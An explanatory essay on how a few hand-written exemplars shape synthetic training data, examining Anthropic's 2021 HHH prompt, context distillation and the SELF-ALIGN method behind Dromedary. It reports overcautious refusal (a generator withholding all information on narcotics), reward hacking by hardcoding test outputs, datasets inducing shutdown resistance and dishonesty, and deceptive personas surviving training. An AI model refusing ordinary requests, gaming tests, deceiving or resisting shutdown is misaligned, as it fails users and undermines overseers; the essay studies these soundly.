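# Hand-written exemplars that steer synthetic data generators

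## What is an exemplar in a generator's prompt, and what does it do?

Large language models learn much of their behaviour as assistants from sample conversations, and language models now write a large share of those samples. The model that writes the data is the generator, and the model that developers train on it is the student, which may be the same model. People steer the generator through its prompt, the text it receives before it writes anything. Besides instructions, the prompt often contains a few exemplars, each a request paired with the answer the prompt's author wants. A prompt may hold one exemplar or five, while the resulting dataset contains tens of thousands of records.

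### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model starts out as a base model. In pre-training, developers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well how books, web pages, code and forum threads continue. A base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible document. An instruction-tuned model, which is trained further to follow requests, replies that the capital is Paris.

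That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of requests and answers and train the model on them with the same objective as before, predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). As Lambert explains, they normally mask the request, so that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, which training reduces. The model therefore learns to write answers like those in the data, but not to write the requests.

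Examples can also change a model's output without training. If a prompt lists three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word alone, a capable model will supply the French. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so the effect lasts only for that prompt.

Exemplars can steer a model's conduct as well as its vocabulary. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, describes how a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant. The user formats the input as a dialogue and puts earlier conversations before it, fourteen in the case the post cites, in which an assistant behaves helpfully, so the most probable continuation is another helpful reply. According to the post, the model is still only predicting text, and the prompt has conditioned its predictions, as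 one conditions a probability on evidence. The assistant's persona is the character that emerges in the answers, including its manner, stated beliefs and apparent values.

### From hand-written answers to synthetic data

A demonstration is any example of wanted behaviour, and for some years developers used demonstrations mainly as training data. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors, whose labelling work included writing answers by hand (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The fine-tuning set had about 13,000 prompts, and in a set that size one careless answer does little damage. An exemplar need not enter the training set, but it affects every record that the generator writes with that exemplar in its prompt.

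Synthetic (model-written) data has since replaced most hand-written answers. Lambert recalls that human datasets of about 10,000 samples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT's release, and judges that synthetic generation "has largely won" for instruction data. Strong models now write better answers at scale than most people can, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets grew accordingly, from 52,000 samples in Stanford's Alpaca (2023) to around a million in the later Tülu 3. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic data as a once-niche technique that is now a core component of alignment pipelines.

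Some generators work without exemplars. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates direct prompting, where the generator has only a description of topic and format, from seed expansion, where the generator expands a small set of examples into a large corpus. Exemplars remain common. For a set of grade-school maths problems, *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) puts five questions with their answers into each prompt. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) uses a single hand-written example and has the generator continue until it has 300 short conversations per class. Those conversations train a small classifier that monitors a model's internal activity rather than an assistant, but it is typical to generate this much data from one hand-written example.

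### The pipeline, step by step

Suppose a company wants an assistant for everyday personal questions. A staff member writes four exemplars, each a plausible request with a good answer, and perhaps a page of general rules. A program then works through a list of 20,000 other requests. For each one, it assembles a prompt containing the rules, the four exemplars, and finally the new request. The generator writes an answer, and the program stores it. The same four exemplars therefore condition all 20,000 answers.

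The next step is filtering. *Grove MoE* (2025) describes a common arrangement, although its pipeline starts from one to two million existing records rather than a handful of exemplars. Several models produce candidate answers. Fixed rules remove bad ones in code, mathematics and logic, and a language model then assesses the rest using a detailed rubric. The rubric is another way to apply human judgement, and it can work against the exemplars. If the staff member's sample answers are blunt and the rubric rewards thoroughness, the filter will remove the bluntest answers before training starts.

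After that the company throws the prompt away. In symbols, let $P$ stand for the written rules, $E$ for the exemplars and $x_i$ for a request. The generator $G$ draws an answer

$$y_i \sim p_G(\,\cdot \mid P, E, x_i),$$

and the student, with weights $\theta$, trains on the answers that survive the filter by reducing the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}),$$

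where $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the $i$-th answer. $P$ and $E$ appear in the first expression and are missing from the second. To reduce the loss, the student has to make answers probable from the request alone which the generator found probable with the exemplars in view. When generator and student are the same model, this is context distillation: training a model to behave without a prompt as it did with one.

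Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) follow this order closely in their SELF-ALIGN method, described in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They append each new query to the exemplars, let a base model answer it, and remove the rules and exemplars before fine-tuning the same model on its own answers.

Dividing the number of records in a synthetic dataset by the number of hand-written exemplars used to generate it gives a rough measure of leverage. In the invented case, that is 5,000 records per exemplar if all 20,000 answers pass the filter.

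### Exemplars, principles and seed prompts

People contribute three kinds of text to a synthetic data pipeline, which summaries of a method often group together as "human data". A seed prompt is a request for a model to answer, or a starting point from which it invents more requests. Seed prompts determine which situations the dataset covers. A principle is a general rule or trait, such as "be candid about what you do not know". An exemplar is a worked example, including its answer. SELF-ALIGN uses 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 exemplars.

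The same text can be a seed prompt or an exemplar, depending on whether the generator is meant to answer it or imitate it. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) began with 175 hand-written tasks, which look like seed prompts. Its program puts eight tasks at a time into the prompt as samples, and the generator writes new tasks like them, so the samples serve as exemplars for writing tasks.

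The difference between a principle and an exemplar is easiest to see in a specific case. Suppose the principle is "Be helpful, and respect the user's own judgement", and a user asks whether to refuse their brother a third loan after he failed to repay the first two.

The prompt might contain an exemplar about a different question, such as whether someone should leave a job with nothing else lined up. The three-sentence sample answer advises against leaving yet, gives the person's low savings as the reason, and adds that the advice changes if the job is making them ill. A likely answer about the loan would then be: "I'd say no this time, and tell him the two unpaid loans are why. If he can't make rent, offer to pay the landlord directly."

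A different exemplar on the same job question might open by saying that an AI system cannot know the person's circumstances, list reasons to stay and reasons to go under two headings, recommend neither, and suggest a financial adviser. If this exemplar replaces the first, the answer about the loan will probably also have headings and a referral, and no recommendation. Both kinds of answer respect the user's judgement, one by offering a frank opinion that the user is free to ignore and the other by withholding an opinion. The principle allows either approach, and the exemplar determines which one the generator follows, even though it doesn't mention brothers or loans.

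Principles can leave a lot of room for interpretation. "Minimize harm", for example, could cover only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's model Claude, a document that states the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from the model. Five open models judged whether responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of scenarios.

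Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in the models' competence, and the models were judging answers, which is a different task from writing them. Still, the models generally disagreed less on the five most disputed rules once He and colleagues prescribed a common method of interpretation, so much of the disagreement seems to come from how the models read the rules.

Lawyers have long dealt with the same gap. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that a general rule has a core of clear meaning and a vague fringe, which decided cases gradually fill in. Hart was equally doubtful about examples on their own. If a father takes off his hat on entering a church to teach his son to do the same, the son cannot tell from the act alone whether he should also copy the hand his father used, his pace, or doing it in the doorway. The sample answer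 about the job has the same defect, since it might be short as a matter of policy or only because the question was easy. SELF-ALIGN addresses this by tying cases to rules, with a short passage of reasoning in its exemplars that names the principles that apply.

### What an exemplar can convey

Format and length are the most obvious features a generator picks up from its exemplars. If the exemplars use bullet points, the generator will tend to use them too. Tone is a little less obvious. Lambert compares two replies to a person panicking about a presentation. One tells them to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other acknowledges the stress before giving much the same advice.

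People who write generator prompts often ask for exactly these surface features. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a prompt for writing a conversation's opening message labels its sample "for style and formatting reference" and forbids the generator to continue the sample's topic. A prompt in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) has the generator infer the style, answer format and expected level of reasoning from the examples, then write new instructions to match.

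However, an exemplar contains more than its label describes. In one SELF-ALIGN exemplar, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The sample answer begins "As an AI language model", gives September 2021 as the limit of its knowledge, and declines to predict. It then names Joe Biden as president at that time and recommends a current source. The answer is polite, rather formal and laid out in bullets. It also shows where the assistant stops answering and declines, and includes a stock phrase with which the assistant identifies itself as a machine. An exemplar on abortion or gun control would also convey a stance, whether it argued for one side or carefully refused to.

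People who create a dataset may not notice everything they have put into it. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for small training sets, of about 150 records each, that read like ordinary data but change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They collected 6,575 such sets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown and recommending self-harm. Machine-learning researchers who read a selection of the sets identified the induced behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

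Because the search was deliberate, the count doesn't show how often an innocent exemplar has such an effect. In the search method most like an ordinary pipeline, the generator also worked from a written description without exemplars. But Ye and colleagues cite an accidental case too, in which Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business skills data that turned out, after release, to have made the model more dishonest.

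Exemplars can set the look of a dataset. It is harder to say how strongly a few of them shape its values and persona, and how much of that influence the student model retains without the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own researchers and labelers, including 40 contractors, rather than to human values at large. But one person can write five exemplars in an afternoon, and if those exemplars do set the character of an assistant that millions use, it matters a lot who that person is and whether anyone else reads the draft.

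## How did fourteen hand-written conversations shape a model's persona?

The fourteen conversations that can make a base model behave like an assistant date from 2021, Anthropic's first year. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted a simple baseline to compare with more elaborate training. They called an AI aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless ("HHH"), and they tried to get this behaviour by prompting alone. A 4,600-word prompt, nearly all of it fictional dialogue between a person and an AI, was enough to produce a usable assistant.

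Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote the fourteen conversations. Their colleagues describe the work as ad hoc. They say the pair finished before any of the evaluations existed and did not tune the text for performance. This order matters because an author who has seen a test can write exemplars that resemble it. But Olsson and Kaplan later helped write most of the evaluations, with Askell and several others. A good score may therefore partly show that the model had learned the pair's idea of a good answer.

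### What the prompt contains

The whole text is public in jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models* on GitHub. It opens with a short preamble that introduces a series of dialogues and lists the assistant's traits. The assistant tries to be helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware and "humble-but-knowledgeable". It adds caveats when it isn't sure, but "doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful". So the prompt contains principles as well as exemplars. Askell and colleagues did not test the conversations without the preamble, so their results reflect the combined effect of both.

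The conversations are much more specific than the preamble. In one, the user asks about the Bangladeshi general election of June 1996. The assistant recommends Google or Wikipedia because its memory is "a bit hazy" and it doesn't want to mislead. The user has no internet access, so the assistant guesses that it was the second election that year and that the Awami League won with 146 of the 300 seats. It puts a question mark after each claim and asks the user to double-check. The figures are right. The exemplar shows the assistant guessing when the user has no better source, but it also attaches a doubtful tone to a correct answer, and a model can copy that tone without being able to tell which facts are shaky. Askell and colleagues had a more general version of this worry. They wanted a model that was honest about its own abilities, and feared that prompting might produce only a facade of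 honesty.

Another user wants a poem that is sceptical of marriage. The assistant names a poem by Yeats and recites all sixteen lines, without sending the user to a search engine, and only then adds that it may have misremembered them. It gives the title as "The Collarbone of a Hair", an obvious mistake, since the animal in the poem is a hare. Whether or not the mistake was deliberate, the exemplar shows the assistant answering before it adds a caveat, the reverse of the election answer. It also shows the assistant supplying material for an opinion without arguing against it.

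In the Jefferson conversation, a parent is angry that their daughter, home for Thanksgiving, went on about how terrible Thomas Jefferson was. The parent insists that Jefferson was a hero who "wrote most of the constitution". The assistant offers to talk about Jefferson or the daughter, and suggests that she was perhaps just being rebellious. When the parent asks whether Jefferson owned many slaves and treated them badly, the assistant confirms it, softens the answer with a remark about the norms of the time, and offers to go into more troubling detail. It never mentions that Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence and was in France when others wrote the Constitution. A generator could learn from this to tell an unwelcome truth when asked, but it could equally learn to soothe an angry user and let a false statement pass.

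One of the longest conversations concerns a friend who lets her child scream and grab things at parties. The user feels bad both about judging her and about keeping quiet. The assistant first checks that the user wants help with "thoughts and feelings" rather than instructions. Then, much as a counsellor would, it repeats what it has heard, suggests a deep breath, asks whether "some part" of the user objects to speaking up, and points out that the user and the friend both care about autonomy. The user decides to describe the child's behaviour to the friend without telling her what to do. The preamble's phrase "emotionally aware" doesn't require this method. A blunter author could have had the assistant recommend a private word with the friend in two sentences.

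The assistant isn't always so reluctant to advise. In one conversation, a user who has had tingling in the left hand for three weeks has been told to go to the emergency room and doubts that this is necessary. The assistant says it isn't a medical expert, but it still goes through a list of emergency symptoms, asks how the tingling began, and gives its best guess that this is probably not an emergency and that an urgent care appointment would be enough.

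Askell and colleagues describe the assistant in these dialogues as always polite, helpful and accurate, but it makes some small errors. Asked how the programming language Python got its name, it guesses that the name is arbitrary, but it comes from Monty Python. Its sample loop begins with a capital "For", which is a syntax error in Python. These errors reflect the ad hoc way the dialogues were written.

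### Moving the prompt into the weights

The models could read 8,192 tokens at a time, and the prompt left only about 1,500 of them for the conversation. Fine-tuning the models on the prompt would free that space, but it has a different effect from keeping the prompt in context. Askell and colleagues explain why with a toy experiment in counting.

A model prompted with the numbers 1 through 63 will assign a very high probability to 64 as the next number. If the model is instead fine-tuned on that list and given an empty prompt, it won't predict 64, however long the training lasts, because it has learned that documents look like this list, which begins at 1. If someone starts a count, the fine-tuned model will continue it with great confidence.

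Let $C$ be the prompt and $X$ the text that follows. Fine-tuning on $C$ shifts the model's general expectations, $P(X)$, towards texts like $C$, whereas prompting uses $P(X \mid C)$, the distribution of text that follows $C$. Fine-tuning on the prompt therefore teaches the model to expect documents about the prompt's subjects, such as spaghetti water and Thomas Jefferson. The developers want the model to respond as the assistant would in a fifteenth conversation, on whatever subject the user brings. Fine-tuning on such a short text also risks overfitting, where the model memorises the text and loses other abilities.

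Context distillation trains for $P(X \mid C)$ directly. If $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ the one in training, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big) = \sum_x p_0(x \mid C)\,\log\frac{p_0(x \mid C)}{p_\theta(x)}.$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Only the fixed model, on the left, has the prompt.

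Because $p_0$ is fixed, training can change only one part of the formula's sum, $-\sum_x p_0(x \mid C)\log p_\theta(x)$. This is the student's average loss on texts sampled from the prompted model. In the present-day pipeline, a company that samples 20,000 answers and fine-tunes on them is minimising an estimate of the same quantity for its chosen requests, if we ignore the effect of any filter.

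Askell and colleagues used existing text instead of sampling answers. Half was ordinary pre-training data, and half was questions and answers from the Stack Exchange forums, with the answers labelled as the assistant's. They put the prompt in front of each piece and ran their largest model over it once. At every token, they stored the fifty most probable next tokens with their probabilities and grouped all other tokens into a fifty-first category. They then trained models of all sizes to match the stored values. For the largest model, this is context distillation in the strict sense. The smaller models were also learning from a more capable model, which makes it harder to compare a small model with the prompt to the same model after distillation.

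On the HHH evaluations, distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the prompt, but most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers added two sample conversations to the fine-tuned model's context. The counting experiment suggests that the fine-tuned model has learned the pattern but needs the start of it in context before it will continue.

### What changed in the model's behaviour

The researchers ran these tests on a family of models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (weights). For the HHH evaluations they wrote about fifty comparisons each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a category called "other". Each comparison pairs a request with a better and a worse answer, and the model scores a point if it favours the better one. They measured this by

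$$I(a,q) = \log\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)},$$

which is how much more probable the answer $a$ becomes once the question $q$ comes before it. Comparing raw probabilities would be awkward when one answer is much longer than the other.

Larger models were more accurate even without the prompt. With it, accuracy was higher and rose faster with model size. The models scored best on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found ironic because the same models made things up freely in conversation. The researchers suspected that the honesty items mostly measured general ability. Each category had only about fifty items, so one model's score in a category has a standard error of around six percentage points. The steady trend across sizes is therefore better evidence than any single result.

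TruthfulQA, which was not yet available when Olsson and Kaplan wrote their prompt, is an outside test of it. Its questions invite popular misconceptions and were chosen so that larger models would do worse. The distilled prompt slightly improved the largest models' scores and seemed to reverse the decline with model size. Using some of TruthfulQA's own questions as the prompt helped far more than the fourteen conversations, which show general good character rather than examples of the task.

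The toxicity test used 1,000 sentence openings, half of them already toxic. The models wrote 25 continuations of each, and an automatic detector scored them. Without the prompt, toxicity increased with model size. Both prompting and distillation reduced it, and for toxic openings the reduction was greater in larger models. But the plain model received only the sentence opening, while the prompted and distilled models received it inside a request to complete the sentence with something "non-toxic", followed by the start of a compliant reply. That request may account for part of the reduction.

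Askell and colleagues also had contractors in the United States chat with two models at once and pick the more helpful and honest reply, in about 6,000 comparisons overall. The full prompt beat a version with only one sample conversation 56% of the time for the 13-billion-parameter model and 53% for the largest. They report that the contractors preferred the prompted model to the distilled version about 53% of the time, though their table of win rates implies 54% at both sizes. They treat this as weak evidence that distillation loses something.

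These margins are small. The same contractors preferred the prompted 52-billion-parameter model to the prompted 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time. Askell and colleagues did not believe the two models were equally capable, so they blamed the contractors' training and incentives. Thirteen extra conversations affected these contractors' preferences about as much as a fourfold increase in model size. Nobody compared one conversation with none, since a model with no prompt would seldom have kept to the dialogue format. The experiment therefore could not show whether much of the benefit came from the first conversation.

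The prompt did little harm to the larger models' abilities. On two sets of programming problems, it confused the small models and slightly helped the two largest. However, to present a problem as dialogue, the researchers began the assistant's reply with a claim that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. The model had tested nothing, and that wording might improve the code that follows regardless of the fourteen conversations.

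### Caution that nobody demonstrated

Most surprisingly, the larger models did better on the harmlessness comparisons with the prompt, and often avoided harmful behaviour in conversation, even though the assistant never turns down a dangerous request in the fourteen conversations. The preamble's list of traits also omits "harmless", and the instructions to contractors mentioned only helpfulness and honesty. Askell and colleagues say they call the prompt the "HHH prompt" for simplicity.

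Their explanation is that a model adopts the persona a prompt implies as well as the behaviour it demonstrates. In Bayesian terms, the prompt is evidence about who is speaking, and polite, careful, well-informed helpers don't usually give directions for building a bomb in the text the model learned from. Larger models are better at recognising the implied persona, which would explain the trend with size.

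One of the fourteen conversations, about housewives, does come quite close to a refusal.

The user asks whether women should stay home. The assistant replies that it is "not up for telling you what people 'should' do" and offers to explain how different cultures have seen the matter. The user demands the right answer twice, the second time in frustration. The assistant apologises and reports the United Nations' position that women have a right to work and to choose whether to marry, but still doesn't give its own opinion. So the model did have one example of an assistant withholding something under pressure. It would still have to generalise from that example to decline a dangerous request, but less than one would expect from the phrase "no refusals".

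### A thinly specified character

If a model fills in caution that nobody wrote, it will fill in other things too. The fourteen conversations don't cover who made the assistant, what it wants, or what happens to it when a conversation ends. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2025) examined the history of this persona in the essay *the void*, which alignment researchers then debated at length.

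In the discussion of *the void*, nostalgebraist restated its central claim that most, and perhaps all, of the conspicuous qualities of today's assistants were either chosen by people early on, "perhaps thoughtlessly", or filled in by models where people could have specified details but didn't. One participant added that models now fill these gaps partly from what people write about language models. Little such writing existed in 2021, but newer base models have been trained on a great deal of text about chatbots, including their failures and the fears they arouse.

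As a remedy, nostalgebraist proposed that developers imagine the being they want, describe it in full, and stop training separately for a short list like "helpful, honest, harmless". Helpfulness would then follow from who the character is, and refusals would become more predictable, because people who knew the character would know what it would never do. The 2021 harmlessness result gives this some support, since caution did follow from a persona there, but it doesn't show that a fuller description would work better than a sparse one. Another participant suggested testing this by training a model to be consistent with the writings of a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, and seeing whether the oddities of invented assistants disappear.

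Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that public discussion of misaligned AI does much to cause misalignment. He imagined a model with only two possible personas, one good and one bad. More talk of misalignment in the pre-training data might shift their relative weight by a couple of bits, a factor of about four. Post-training applies pressure orders of magnitude greater, so it determines which persona the model ends up with. If he is right, a few exemplars at the start should matter little after heavy post-training, unless they also shape the data used in it.

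The best answer to Hubinger was that many characters behave well during training, including deceptive ones. Training pressure can't select between characters that give the same answers, so the model's prior from earlier training would determine which one it ends up with. Vivek Hebbar thought Hubinger's point might halve the worry at best. Jan Kulveit suggested that strong pressure could even entrench something bad, such as a persona "really fluent in doublethink". None of them had measurements, and the disagreement depends on how much of a starting persona survives later training.

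Sam Marks was sceptical for a more practical reason. Developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident, for instance when a model passes a programming test by writing the expected outputs directly into its code. A good character on paper won't hold up if training keeps rewarding the opposite. Marks thought it would help more to improve oversight, or to persuade the model that the rewarded behaviour is compatible with good character. The essay still had some influence. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model*, which Marks co-wrote the following year, credits nostalgebraist among those who had already discussed its ideas.

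The writer known as janus argued that one assistant's persona can reach others because transcripts of earlier models end up in the pre-training data of later ones. In janus's view, these transcripts have more influence than any particular discussion about AI. janus gave the example of Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. If developers punish every mention of Sydney, a later model may learn to hide the resemblance, so janus thought it better to let the model acknowledge Sydney and explain how it differs. Habits that two people wrote into a prompt could in principle spread in the same way to models that were never given that prompt.

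Other replies questioned whether the void is as unusual, or as empty, as the essay suggests. Richard Ngo observed that people also begin with vague identities. A child wants to be "polite" before knowing what that involves, and works it out over time. Chris Leong noted that developers now write detailed specifications. Another participant credited Claude's richer character to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model judge answers against written principles. Later character training extends that method. Claude's 2026 constitution is more than 35,000 tokens long, according to the programmer Simon Willison, which is about five times the length of the 2021 prompt.

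A fuller description of an AI's personality gives its author more power, and one participant thought this was why "helpful, honest, harmless" had stayed so sparse. AI companies feel entitled to remove what is obviously bad, but much less entitled to decide what should replace it. The same participant liked the idea of asking the novelist Alexander Wales to write an advanced AI's personality, but realized this would make Wales one of the most significant influences on the future. At least one acquaintance disliked Wales's vision of utopia, and the participant was uneasy about imposing a single worldview on everyone.

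## How do five exemplars produce a whole training set in self-alignment?

Anthropic's 2021 prompt used fourteen conversations to turn a base model into a usable assistant. In 2023, Sun and colleagues had a base model write an entire training set from five exemplars. Their SELF-ALIGN method turned LLaMA-65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, into an assistant named Dromedary. By their count, the method needed fewer than 300 lines written by people. By comparison, Stanford trained Alpaca on 52,000 records answered by a commercial OpenAI model.

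### The four stages

The method first generates requests from 195 seed prompts. Of these, 175 come from SELF-INSTRUCT, and LLaMA expanded them into 267,597 requests using much the same procedure as that paper. Sun and colleagues wrote the other 20 to draw out questions that a model with fixed knowledge can't answer or tends to get wrong. Each consists of a question type, a topic and a sample question, such as "real-time information", "Weather" and a question about the weather in New York. LLaMA invented new topics for every type and then wrote questions about them, which added 99,121 requests. The researchers call this step "red-teaming", a term for provoking a model into failure, but none of the 20 seed questions is a request for help with anything harmful.

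In the second stage, LLaMA answers the requests. Its prompt contains the 16 principles, the 5 exemplars and one new request. Each exemplar has a line or two labelled "internal thoughts" between the question and the answer, where the assistant identifies the kind of question and lists the numbered rules that apply. LLaMA follows the same pattern. With $P$ for the principles, $E$ for the exemplars and $x_i$ for the request, it first writes thoughts $z_i$ and then an answer $y_i$:

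$$z_i \sim p_G(\,\cdot \mid P, E, x_i), \qquad y_i \sim p_G(\,\cdot \mid P, E, x_i, z_i).$$

The principles and exemplars take up about 1,800 tokens, so Sun and colleagues allowed only 256 tokens for the thoughts and the answer together. A filter then removed poor answers and left 258,878 of the 366,718 records, or about 52,000 per exemplar.

In the third stage, "principle engraving", the researchers fine-tuned the original LLaMA on the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, without the principles, exemplars or thoughts. The training data therefore includes answers that decline a question, but not the rules that led to them. This is close to context distillation, except that a short introduction replaces the long prompt. The introduction gives the assistant's name and the date of its training data, and describes it as helpful, ethical and reliable. Sun and colleagues also added 910 records about the model's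 identity, adapted from the open chatbot project Vicuna. The 300 lines don't include the introduction or these records, though both directly concern the assistant's persona. The researchers report that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than LLaMA with the full prompt. In Anthropic's 2021 experiment, by contrast, contractors slightly preferred the prompted model.

The engraved model sometimes recited a Wikipedia passage instead of answering, and its answers were too short, which is unsurprising given the short sample answers and the 256-token limit. To fix this, Sun and colleagues added a step called "verbose cloning". They wrote a prompt describing an "extensive" version of the assistant, had the engraved model answer the requests again in up to 512 tokens, and trained the original LLaMA on the 358,777 results. The final Dromedary therefore trains only on answers from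 the engraved model, which was itself trained on answers that LLaMA wrote with the five exemplars in its prompt.

### What the five exemplars show

The appendix prints all five. The sorting exemplar has two turns, each with its own thoughts.

| Question | Rules named in the thoughts | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who is president of the US in 2025? | 3 helpful, 7 candor, 12 dated knowledge | Declines to predict, names Joe Biden as president in 2021, suggests checking a current source |
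| Who is Zhiqing Sun? | 2 informative, 3 helpful, 7 candor, 10 clarification | Says it lacks information about every person in the world, asks for context |
| Write a program to sort a list of six numbers; then, what is the output? | 5 reasoning, 13 step-by-step, 15 creative; then 11 numerical sensitivity, 16 operational | Writes a short Python program, then gives the sorted list |
| What is the weather? | 3 helpful, 7 candor, 9 static | Says it has no live data, suggests a website or the news |
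| Tell me about alpaca's family | 2 informative, 6 multi-aspect, 8 knowledge recitation | Describes alpacas and their zoological family, "according to my knowledge from Wikipedia" |

The assistant declines three of the five questions, wholly or in part, always because it doesn't know the answer. It never refuses a request as harmful. No exemplar mentions rule 1 (ethical), rule 4 (check that a question is valid and ethical) or rule 14 (present both sides of a controversy), so the generator had only a sentence of instruction on the matters most people mean by "values".

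The generator sometimes applied the rules crudely. Sun and colleagues print a selected example for every rule. When asked which narcotic is the most lethal, the generator cites rule 1 and the illegality of narcotics, then refuses to give any information about them. A drug counsellor or a worried parent could have asked that question. None of the exemplars gave a frank answer to a similar question, which might have shown the generator when not to refuse. In the example for rule 14, the generator answers a question about specialised training in universities with one argument on each side, and the second largely reverses the first.

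Naming a rule doesn't guarantee that the generator follows it either. When asked to write about its family, the generator names rule 10, which requires it to seek clarification, but then replies that it has no family and apologises, without asking anything. When asked to share something positive from its day, it replies that it has no sensors to perceive the world, but then adds that it has learned many new things and helped many people.

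### A sample of candour with the wrong date

The presidential exemplar is meant to show honesty about the limits of a model's knowledge. In its thoughts, the assistant notes that the question concerns 2025 while its own knowledge ends in 2021. Its answer gives the more precise limit of September 2021.

LLaMA's training data has no such limit. According to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), 67% of the mixture comes from five dumps of CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from 2017 to 2020. Another 15% is C4, a filtered web collection that *Dated Data* (2024) traces to a single dump from April 2019. Together they make up 82% of the data (*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, 2024). The Wikipedia text, 4.5% of the mixture, is more recent, from June to August 2022, and the model went through it more than twice during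 training. *LLaMA* gives no dates for the code, books, papers and forum posts that make up the rest.

The sample answer therefore both overstates and understates what LLaMA's training data covers. The data included little about most of 2021, because its web pages stop in 2020, but it also included an encyclopedia from the summer of 2022. If a user asks which country won the most gold medals at the Winter Olympics of February 2022, an assistant trained on this exemplar may say that it can't know, even though the answer may well have been in LLaMA's training data.

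Sun and colleagues don't explain why they chose September 2021. OpenAI gave that date as the knowledge cutoff for the models behind ChatGPT, so they may have borrowed it, perhaps along with the phrase "As an AI language model".

A language model can't look up the age of its training data, so if its fine-tuning records attach September 2021 to every question about recent events, it will learn to give that date regardless of when its data ends. The generator readily copied the September 2021 sentence. When asked for the characters in the 2023 season of *Stranger Things*, it repeated the sentence almost word for word, then introduced "the following information" with a first item saying that it had no information about the 2023 season.

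The exemplar probably did some good, since inventing a president would be worse. But it also shows how a model can acquire the facade of honesty that Askell and colleagues worried about in 2021, by learning to admit ignorance convincingly regardless of what it knows. The exemplar isn't solely responsible, since the prompt's opening line and the introduction used in fine-tuning also mention September 2021, and rule 12 mentions 2021.

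### Traces of the exemplars in Dromedary's answers

Dromedary's own answers, written after training and without the exemplars, show what it kept. Sun and colleagues print 21 of them.

The exemplars' influence is clearest in a template that Dromedary reuses. In the exemplars about the president and the weather, the assistant begins "As an AI language model", says what it cannot do, continues with "However, I can", and gives a numbered list. Dromedary uses this template to refuse help with breaking into someone's online accounts, joining a white supremacist group and stealing from a grocery store. Rule 1 presumably accounts for the refusals, but their form comes from exemplars about things the assistant doesn't know.

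The template works well enough for those requests, but badly for "Can you trust Asians?", one of a published set of sensitive questions. Dromedary's answer contains a disclaimer that it can't be definitive, followed by three purported survey results on how favourably Americans view Asians. It includes no objection to the premise. The answer from OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 is that trust depends on the individual. Sun and colleagues wrote nothing about race in their exemplars, but they did use a disclaimer followed by a list of facts, and that layout comes across as a moral position in response to this question.

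Even a grammatical slip in the weather exemplar, which recommends that the user "1. check" a forecast, "2. or by watching" the news, reappeared in later outputs. When someone asked for directions to a mall, the generator suggested a map "2. or by asking a local resident". When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, Dromedary recommended checking the library for books on meditation, "2. or by searching" the internet. Nobody would write a principle requiring that phrase, so it is good evidence of copying from an exemplar. Dromedary's answer also shows poor judgement, because it treats a nonsensical question as a gap in the assistant's knowledge.

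In two cases Dromedary reused an exemplar's wording but missed what the exemplar was meant to teach. When asked about today's weather in New York, nearly the same question as in the weather exemplar, it began "Here is what I know about the weather in New York today" and recited the city's population and area instead of saying that it lacked live data. When asked who Zhiqing Sun is, the exact question in another exemplar, it invented a professor in Santa Cruz, born in 1966. Both answers open with words from the alpaca exemplar, the only one that demonstrates reciting encyclopedic facts.

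Sun and colleagues list these two answers as failures but don't trace the cause. Verbose cloning may be one cause, because its prompt includes a promise to give users "a wealth of knowledge", which favours reciting something over admitting ignorance. The exemplars may also have conflicted, since a question about a named person or city also resembles the alpaca question. A few printed answers can't show how common either failure was.

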